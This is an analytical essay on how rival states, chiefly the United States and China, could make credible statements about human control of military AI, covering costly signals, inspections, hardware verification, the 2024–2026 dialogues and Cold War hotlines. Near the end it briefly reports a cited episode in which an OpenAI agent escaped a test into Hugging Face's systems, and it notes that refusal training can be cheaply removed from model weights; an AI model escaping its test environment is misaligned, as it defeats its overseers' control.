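Accepting the inspection is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile plans or a weak position would lose too much by imitating. According to *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), such acts can reassure a rival only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A state that opens a command post to inspectors risks letting them learn something useful for an attack, and it will do so only if it values the resulting calm. Kydd discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War in these terms. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects, though the participants faced much lower stakes than states do.

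A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. They differ in when the state bears the burden and whether it can avoid it.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example from CSET | How a deceiver might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test AI models | Break the promise once the prize is large enough |
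| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Large investment in test facilities | Pay, then carry on as planned |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | Keep paying until it is ready to act |
| Reducible cost | At once, but later conduct can earn some of it back | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret | Write off the money |

Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or installment costs could reassure anyone about overwhelming AI power. An aggressive state on its way to such power has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals quiet, so it would willingly bear those costs. They have more hope for reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment, although hardly any government has tried this. A smaller cost might be enough to make A's statements about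 its warning software believable, because A would gain less by deceiving B about an approval rule than about world domination.

A law would bind a government more firmly than a speech. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress should set a statutory minimum of human involvement in lethal force. ARI argues from operational risk, but the law could also give Beijing a reason to believe the commitment, because repealing it would take a public vote. Rivals would still worry about secret exceptions. They would also have heard the US Secretary of War call for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and CSET warns that signals sent together can contradict each other. Lonergan adds that a rival's doubt about whether a government can take decisions back from its AI may be enough to undermine reassurance.

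Concern for its reputation can give a state a reason not to lie, even in a plain statement. Fearon acknowledges in a footnote that his result changes if the two states are likely enough to meet again in similar situations. A government that lies about one drone accident may not be believed about the next. But the lie has to be exposed, and exposing it can mean revealing intelligence capabilities. After Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration showed that Moscow was lying about the attack by releasing intercepted radio traffic, which also revealed what American listeners could hear. A false statement about launch authority might stay hidden until a war, when a damaged reputation would matter little.

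A promise that reflected one leader's intentions may mean little under the next, or under the same leader with far more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and think regular diplomacy can help by refreshing the assurances. But in her 2026 book, which New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises, Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control.

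### Why an honest state may refuse to prove its case

In the worked example, 14 of the 70 restrained states refuse the inspection. Refusing makes them look guilty, but they may only be protecting secrets unrelated to launch authority.

Fearon describes Japan in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Japan's chief of staff thought it had about an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. A franker exchange might have led Russia to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and if Japan had proved its strength by explaining how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

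*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) distinguishes ordinary weapons, such as tanks, from clandestine capabilities that may stop working once the enemy learns of them, such as a method of breaking into its missile controls. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability. Green and Long advise governments to conceal a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter. They think a government can more readily reveal one that is not unique, especially if the rival will be slow to respond. They suggest that this may explain the Flight 007 decision.

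AI systems are often worth keeping secret. If A proved that its software could spot B's mobile launchers by revealing which visual cues it relied on, B's crews could start hiding those cues the same week. A could try to show what the software can do while concealing how it does it. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let Soviet intelligence learn that the technology worked but fed it false details about how. This may have helped deterrence, but it is a poor model for reassurance, because a rival who knows the history will wonder what is false in the next demonstration. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a capability to make competitors waste money on countermeasures.

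The same problem obstructs inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to check. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no inspection can satisfy both governments. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

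By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections anyway, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and Iraq's obstruction contributed to the war of 2003.

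The trade-off also makes the inspection in the worked example less informative. Suppose the inspection would expose so much that only 30% of restrained states accepted it, while delegating states behaved as before. Acceptance would then lower B's estimate only to 0.22, and refusal would raise it to 0.33. B would learn little, even though most states like A had nothing to hide about delegation.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian ones, and for those kept near a state's other secrets. They therefore consider warships easier to limit than cyber weapons. Military AI has all these features. An engineer can copy a model in minutes, and a command post contains much that A wants to hide from B. Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to adapt civilian AI to military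 use.

### What a state can safely tell

A can disclose some facts about its AI systems without helping B defeat them. For example, A can say which tasks it gives to AI and which it keeps for people, because B gains little military advantage from knowing. The United States already publishes some of its doctrine. In January 2023, the Pentagon released an updated version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

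Disclosing approval rules takes more care. A loses little by disclosing that a general must authorise any alert of the missile forces, but if it also disclosed that authorisation usually takes six minutes, B would know how fast a surprise attack had to be. A can also describe who runs the tests, what kinds of conditions they cover and what would lead the military to withdraw a system, but a list of failed tests would show B how to fool the software.

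*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Participants proposed sharing evaluations, joint exercises to find flaws, and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. They argued that states could cooperate on safety research while keeping performance research to themselves. That separation works for a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making but less well for a weapon, because a method that stops software from mistaking an airliner for a bomber also makes it better at finding bombers.

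The facts that are safest to share also tend to be vague. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. An American official could quote the directive accurately and still leave out most of the AI that shapes a decision to strike. The statement "a human decides" is just as vague. It could describe an officer who studies the raw radar data for ten minutes, or one who has eight seconds to approve a recommendation. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in similarly general terms.

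To be useful, A's statement would have to specify what the officer sees, how long the officer has, and what the system does if nobody answers. A will be reluctant to give B some of these details, and B cannot easily check any of them. One advantage of published rules over private assurances is that thousands of people have to follow them. If A's practice differs from its published rule, many officers will know, and one of them may talk.

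The official who makes the statement may not have all the facts either. Green and Long write that the United States protects its most sensitive programmes by admitting only a few people to each. Even in classified wargames, organisers sometimes ask players to trust that a secret capability exists and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A diplomat without access to a programme could honestly give B a description that is a year out of date.

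### Checking by intelligence and demonstration

Economists who study communication distinguish cheap talk from what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. These are the two ends of a continuum, and each way of checking a statement moves it closer to the verifiable end.

The least intrusive method is for B to use its own satellites, intercepts and spies. Several Cold War treaties relied on this, and Coe and Vaynman find that most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

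Monitoring from a distance works for the largest AI facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that one study using open sources is enough to show that outsiders can detect sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But warning software can run on far fewer chips, and finding them would not reveal who has authority to launch. To learn that, B would need a copy of A's standing orders or a source on A's staff. A's software might classify extra reconnaissance flights as a threat, as Green's players feared.

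A statement can still help intelligence analysts by giving them something definite to test. If A has said that an officer reviews every alert, and B intercepts an alert sent half a second after a radar contact, B has learned that A lied or that the rule has an exception.

A could also invite B's officers to watch an exercise in which the software recommends an alert and then waits until a colonel approves it. A needs to establish that its software never acts alone, but a demonstration would prove only that it can wait for approval. The software might not always wait, and the version shown might not be the one that A uses in a crisis.

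Negative claims of this kind are hard to verify, Patell and Guest explain, because a rival must believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous ability or tendency and that there are no systems it does not know about. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so A would have to show that nobody had altered its software since the demonstration.

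### Technical verification

Nuclear inspectors had something easier to measure than AI. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check the readings against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

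*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays a more hopeful argument by Mauricio Baker that AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification if it focused on hardware such as chips and if governments prepared the methods in advance. Much of the technical work of 2025 and 2026 takes this approach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector could later ask the owner to show that its declared computing jobs match the fingerprints, which would expose any undeclared work.

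This could help enforce a limit on training large models. It is harder to imagine in a command post, because A would have to let B attach a device to the cables that carry its warning data. Even if the device recorded only fingerprints of the data, it might reveal when the post was busy.

Another approach uses the chip itself. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can produce a report on the software they have loaded, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that such verification methods need more research and development before they are good enough to govern AI. They have to supply convincing evidence while protecting commercial and national security secrets, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off on a smaller scale. Beijing would also have to trust a key installed by an American company.

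*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to A's problem. It suggests fitting tamper-resistant devices to the chips in drones and other military systems so that the hardware enforces a rule about what the software may do. The paper calls the idea "quite speculative", and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

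All these methods would have to work against a government determined to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars trying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term "treaty-grade verification" for checks that hold up even if the inspected party takes every chance to deceive. No method yet meets that standard for a claim about what a military's software may do without approval.

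A might do better to make the human step physical. If a missile could not launch until someone turned a key on a circuit with no connection to the network, inspectors could examine the circuit without seeing the software. They would still have to check that there was no second circuit, and do so inside a missile base, where A keeps many other secrets. A third party that both governments trusted might be able to inspect on B's behalf and report only whether the key was real.

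## Direct talks between governments

At a scheduled meeting, officials can ask what a published statement means. If A's foreign minister has announced that an officer must approve every alert, B's delegation can ask what the officer sees on the screen and what the software does if nobody responds. A's delegation may answer, refuse, or promise to check with the defence ministry, and B can learn a little from any of these responses. If the talks are held every year, B can also compare the answers from one year to the next.

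### What officials can learn

Doctrine is probably the easiest subject for talks, because governments already publish some of it. Talks can reveal the exceptions, such as the decision-support software that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover.

Officials can also find out whether they mean the same thing by the same words. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, points to Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". Such a phrase can refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's technology and national security from foreign threats. "Strategic stability" can cause similar confusion. Nuclear specialists use it when discussing the pressure to strike first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based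 on fairness and reciprocity. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi applies the phrase to the relationship as a whole, then discusses trade, drugs and online fraud. An American nuclear planner and a Chinese diplomat could both use the term without noticing that they meant different things.

Talks may also show which risks the other side fears. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", but adds that Beijing also considers how AI might affect the Communist Party's hold on power. When a Chinese official mentions a "security risk", American officials may therefore be wrong to assume it is a military one.

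A delegation list shows who handles the subject. A government needs to know which office on its rival's side could explain a strange alert, and whether the delegates it meets have any authority over that office. The US-China talks have been weak on this point from the start.

### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry also has an arms control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science ministry, economic planning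 commission, internet regulator and industry ministry in supporting roles, but no military body from either country.

The Americans came mainly to discuss safety, misuse and security. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the meeting more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US export controls on AI chips. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, which Washington did not endorse.

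Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project. Both expressed interest in continuing, but they had not held another official AI dialogue by September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

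Asia Society argues that the channel lapsed because generalist diplomats and White House aides ran it, so no technical agency had a stake in continuing it when the presidency changed hands in January 2025. Geopolitechs adds that the new administration showed little enthusiasm and cared more about chips. Both accounts are plausible, but neither explains why the same officials, still in office for eight months after Geneva, did not hold a second round.

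### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A newsletter on Chinese AI policy, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, attributes this to the Geneva dialogue. The dialogue did come first, but many officials shape summit statements, and the leaders might have agreed on this one without Geneva.

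This is the most precise US-China statement on human control, since it names both a kind of weapon and a decision. A could still comply while letting software watch for launches, estimate the chance of an attack, put missile crews on alert and recommend a target list, as long as a person gave the final order. Neither government had said that it gave AI the authority to launch, so the statement required no visible change from either, and it included no information about their existing systems.

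Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to build on it. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and on more detailed, operational ways to assess and control the risks. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia. Each side would learn more about the other by negotiating such detailed rules, because officials cannot agree on limits on AI without revealing something about where they already use it.

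### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching announcement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready.

American officials did talk about it in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to set them up while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. This subject is narrower than the one in the Chinese announcement and has little to do with either country's armed forces, so the two governments could cooperate on it without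 learning anything about each other's missile warning software.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July. In early September, Xiao was still urging the two governments to move quickly. She said Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims, so most of the proposals had come from Americans.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first known official exchange on AI under the new arrangement took place as part of trade negotiations. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a dialogue that would also let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Chinese state media outlet Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)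 placed the AI discussions within "consultations on economic and trade issues".

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then published separate texts, and the news article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The last two rows of the table below come from the Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting, as Lonergan quotes it.

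| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
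| Misuse | Nothing in the passage on the dialogue | "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Human control | Nothing in the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference may be harmless, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for AI in general. An American official who took the research meaning could conclude that a fault in a targeting program is not an SI incident, while a Chinese official would clearly consider it an AI incident.

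The White House also wrote "by November" where Beijing wrote "in November", so a meeting in October would fit only the White House's wording. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, presumably because they counted the New York talks as an earlier one.

The sentence on human control appears in the Chinese readout and covers all AI, civilian and military, but it does not specify who must exercise the control or when. Beijing also announced a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments thus kept military communication separate from the AI dialogue, although a misread AI warning would concern both channels.

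### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations before the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command.

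In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi still met for about an hour and parted on warm terms. They also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so AI can have taken up only a small part of that hour.

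After Trump and Xi discussed AI, Trump told NBC that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account. He said the presidents had agreed always to keep people "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let SI act autonomously in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

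The account on the Chinese government's website does not confirm this. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the sentence as Xi's own view, although elsewhere it reports things that "the two sides agreed". Xi had used almost the same words in a speech in Shanghai in July, so the Shenzhen readout contained nothing new about Chinese policy.

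The word "risks" is also ambiguous. The English text on the government site refers to "safety risks", while a nearly identical sentence on Xinhua's own site has "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. An American official would usually associate safety with accidents and security with attacks or spies.

Bessent's account and Beijing's may differ for several reasons. Xi may have agreed to the military point in private and preferred not to publish it. Bessent may have heard Xi's usual line about human control during a conversation about weapons and combined the two. Or Trump may have made the point and taken Xi's silence for consent. The public accounts do not show which explanation is right. Until Beijing repeats the commitment, it is an American official's report of what a Chinese leader accepted. That makes it weaker evidence about Chinese policy than the 2024 nuclear statement,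 which Chinese scholars openly describe as a shared position.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Neither the Chinese government's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a session. Officials could have met quietly, or talked about AI during trade consultations, as they did in September. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement on human involvement would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

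### "Involved" and "major"

Even if Bessent's account is accurate and both governments mean to keep the commitment, A and B could adopt it and still know very little about each other's weapons.

A person can be involved in a strike in many ways. An officer might study the evidence and choose each target, approve a list of fifty targets drawn up by software, or switch on a system in the morning that fires by itself all day. A general who wrote the rules of engagement six months earlier is also involved. B would care a great deal about which of these A meant, since only the officer who studies the evidence is likely to catch a mistake by the software.

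Bessent's own statements also vary in scope. He spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover even a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Navies have used such guns for decades because people react too slowly, and neither government probably meant to give them up. Later in the interview he said only that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. That wording would allow a person to launch a swarm of drones that then find their own targets.

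"Major" is the more troublesome word. Sinking an aircraft carrier would surely count, and jamming a single radar probably would not. But inadvertent escalation usually starts with small acts. In the example of A and B, the trouble began with an alert, before anyone had fired. If A's software had ordered the alert by itself, A could truthfully say it had never let AI take a major military action.

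Officials could narrow these terms without revealing how any software works. They might agree that putting nuclear forces on alert counts as "major", or that "involved" means a named officer can see the underlying evidence and can say no. If a government rejected even these definitions, its rival would learn something from the refusal. Bessent's statement gives American officials a reason to ask for the definitions, but since Beijing has been silent, they also have reason to ask first whether China agrees with the statement at all.

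### The United States and Russia

Washington and Moscow have no publicly known AI dialogue like the one between Washington and Beijing. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985. The other subjects Croucher (2026) picks out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* are United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts. Sun had proposed extending the 2024 statement on human control to Russia, and the declaration would have been an obvious occasion to do so.

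China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An AI dialogue might let Chinese officials discuss how nuclear commanders use software without conceding that they are negotiating arms control. So far there is no public sign that they have used AI talks this way.

### The case for talks

Former American officials argue that the United States should talk to China about AI for its own protection. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says that talks show where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. She asks how Americans could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

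The second half of Chu's argument weakens the first. If American officials attend in order to find weaknesses they can exploit, Chinese officials have good reason to say little, and they can read her argument in the South China Morning Post. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty with inspections. Her point holds best for information that both sides gain from sharing, such as which kinds of software failure have frightened them.

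Xiao argues that talks would help in a crisis even if neither side outwits the other. If one side's AI malfunctioned and the other suspected an attack, officials who already knew their counterparts and shared some vocabulary would at least know whom to ask. She also cites an episode in which an OpenAI agent escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open Chinese model helped contain it. This example supports her argument less than it seems to, because anyone can download an open model without any dialogue between governments.

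Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, values regular meetings between lower-level officials because they could help the present calm last. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which is a good argument for building contacts that would continue after both men leave office.

### The case against, and some replies

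Kimmel, who supports talks and has experience of them, says some sessions turn into "energetic airings of grievances". The Geneva talks partly fit this description, since they included complaints about misuse and chips. Grievances can be informative because they show which measures hurt, but both governments had already made these complaints in public.

Other dialogues have stopped for reasons unrelated to their subject. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. If Beijing treats the AI dialogue as a central part of the relationship, as it did in Geneva according to Geopolitechs, the talks may stop during a crisis, when the two sides most need to understand each other's AI. What officials had already learned would remain useful, though it would soon become outdated.

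Some American critics also worry about what Beijing may demand in return for attending talks. Xiao's advice to hold off on sanctions before a meeting is reasonable as diplomacy, but if Washington followed it every time, China could delay new chip controls by agreeing to a date. The Shenzhen meeting is somewhat reassuring, because the United States announced its restrictions three days beforehand and Xi still came, even greeting Trump at the airport. But a summit is harder to cancel than a meeting of experts, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether the restrictions affected the AI dialogue.

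A more cynical objection is that both governments may want talks without action. A dialogue adds to a summit's list of achievements and makes each leader look responsible, while drawn-out negotiations delay binding rules. Kimmel recalls that during Xi's 2015 visit to Washington, the two governments agreed not to knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and nobody could enforce it because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had sought the 2026 talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls afterward.

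The two governments have kept competing. In the interview where he announced the agreement on human involvement, Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This partly answers the objection that the talks are a cover for stalling, since the 2026 agreements do not limit what either country may build and Washington did not delay its chip controls for the talks. Critics would have a stronger case if Congress or the Pentagon began to postpone their own safeguards because talks were under way.

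Kimmel's main reply is that the AI dialogue should cover only dangers that threaten both countries. He would leave export controls to the economic channels and accept that the two countries will never agree on censorship. Keeping these issues separate is harder because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and the same treasury secretary and vice premier are in charge of both.

He also asked seven former officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues, and six people who worked on AI safety or unofficial talks, to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance of progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of a productive dialogue on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The topics rated highest on importance and feasibility combined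 were AI's role in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on AI models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

Kimmel chose the participants largely from his own contacts, so the ratings show only what a few experienced people think. They do suggest a dilemma, because most of the promising topics concern outsiders whom both governments fear, and officials could make real progress on them without making either side's military AI less opaque. Nuclear risk is the exception, and the former officials considered it feasible despite having the most experience of failed talks.

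### Expertise and authority

Even willing governments may send people who cannot answer the questions. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the officials who understand advanced models are usually not the ones with the power to make decisions. Most of the US government's expertise in testing these models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small part of the Commerce Department. The center cannot order companies to do anything, and the White House pushed out its new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff for the subject. Beijing has many agencies with an interest in AI, but none clearly empowered to judge the risks of advanced models.

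Asia Society is mainly concerned with commercial models, and for military AI the gap is wider. Neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier for the economy is in charge of a missile warning system. The State Department's arms control bureau has formal responsibility for escalation risk, and Asia Society considers it best suited to handle that part of the dialogue. The bureau's officials would still need someone from the Pentagon to join them and a Chinese officer to take part on the other side. Until the delegations include such people, the talks can establish what each government wants to say about human control, but little about what its armed forces do.

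### Reciprocity

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports, model testing and red lines for AI in nuclear command, but says China would not accept rules and reviews that Washington had defined alone. Many Chinese officials probably share that condition. She also wants limits on the agenda, so that "AI security" does not become an excuse to restrict civilian technology or scientific contacts, and she wants developing countries to have a say in global rules.

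Her demand is fair, though hard to meet. Bessent's offer to compare methods for testing models would draw on American methods, but China has no obvious single body to supply its own. Xiao also complains that a Chinese agenda is missing, and Beijing can hardly object to an American framework if it proposes nothing in its place. Equal disclosure can also be riskier for one side than the other. If A has ten satellites that can find mobile launchers and B has one, exchanging data on how their detection software fails could expose far more of A's forces than of B's.

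A and B could avoid most of this by agreeing on a short list of questions, writing their answers separately and exchanging them at the same moment. Neither would then see how frank the other had been before answering. Both would have to say whether software can raise the alert level of nuclear forces without an order, and which office should take a call about a suspected malfunction. A's answers might be false, but B would have specific claims to check against its own intelligence and could ask the same questions again the following year.

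## Crisis hotlines and why some go unanswered

Officials from A and B may agree at a meeting which office should take a call about a suspected malfunction, but they cannot be sure anyone there will answer during a crisis. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times. The United States has had lines to Beijing since 1998, but Chinese officials have often declined to use them when tensions were highest.

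### The Washington-Moscow link

In October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter proposing a way out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. It took nearly twelve hours to reach him because embassy staff in Moscow had to translate, encode and transmit it. The following June, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva agreed to set up a direct link between the two capitals. Kennedy (1963) said that day that an age of "fast-moving events requires quick, dependable communications" in an emergency.

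The Washington-Moscow hotline, which was never a red telephone, began as a double teleprinter link, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A teleprinter prints at one end what an operator types at the other, and the two governments exchanged machines so that each could print the other's alphabet. A leader's staff wrote a message in their own language, an operator sent it through a cipher machine, and staff at the far end deciphered, translated and delivered it. Military personnel at the Pentagon did this work on the American side. The 1963 memorandum made each government responsible for keeping its end running continuously and delivering messages promptly to its head of government, according to *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists.

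Typing is slower than talking, but the delay was partly deliberate. Freeman and McFarland quote the reason for using telegraphs, which was to "allow time to carefully read and then respond". A written message also avoids the mistakes a hurried interpreter might make and gives both sides the same record.

The cipher helped to show who had sent a message. Both ends held identical paper tapes of random characters and used each stretch of tape only once. Teleprinter code represents each letter as a row of five holes or blanks. With 1 for a hole and 0 for a blank, A is 11000 and P is 01101. To send A when the next character on the tape was P, the machine sent a 1 wherever the two rows differed and a 0 wherever they matched, which gave 10101, or Y. The receiving machine applied the same rule to Y and the P on its own tape to recover A. A message sent by anyone without the tape would decode to gibberish,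 so a readable message almost certainly came from the other government.

Tampering was still possible, because an intruder on the cable who correctly guessed part of a message could have changed those letters without having the tape. Modern systems can add a digital signature, a code computed from the whole message and a secret key, which no longer matches the message if anyone alters a single character.

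The two governments later added satellite circuits and, under a US-Soviet agreement of 1984, fax machines. Leaders could then send maps and charts as well as text, and send them much faster.

The link proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Moscow might have concluded that the United States was joining the war on Israel's side. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

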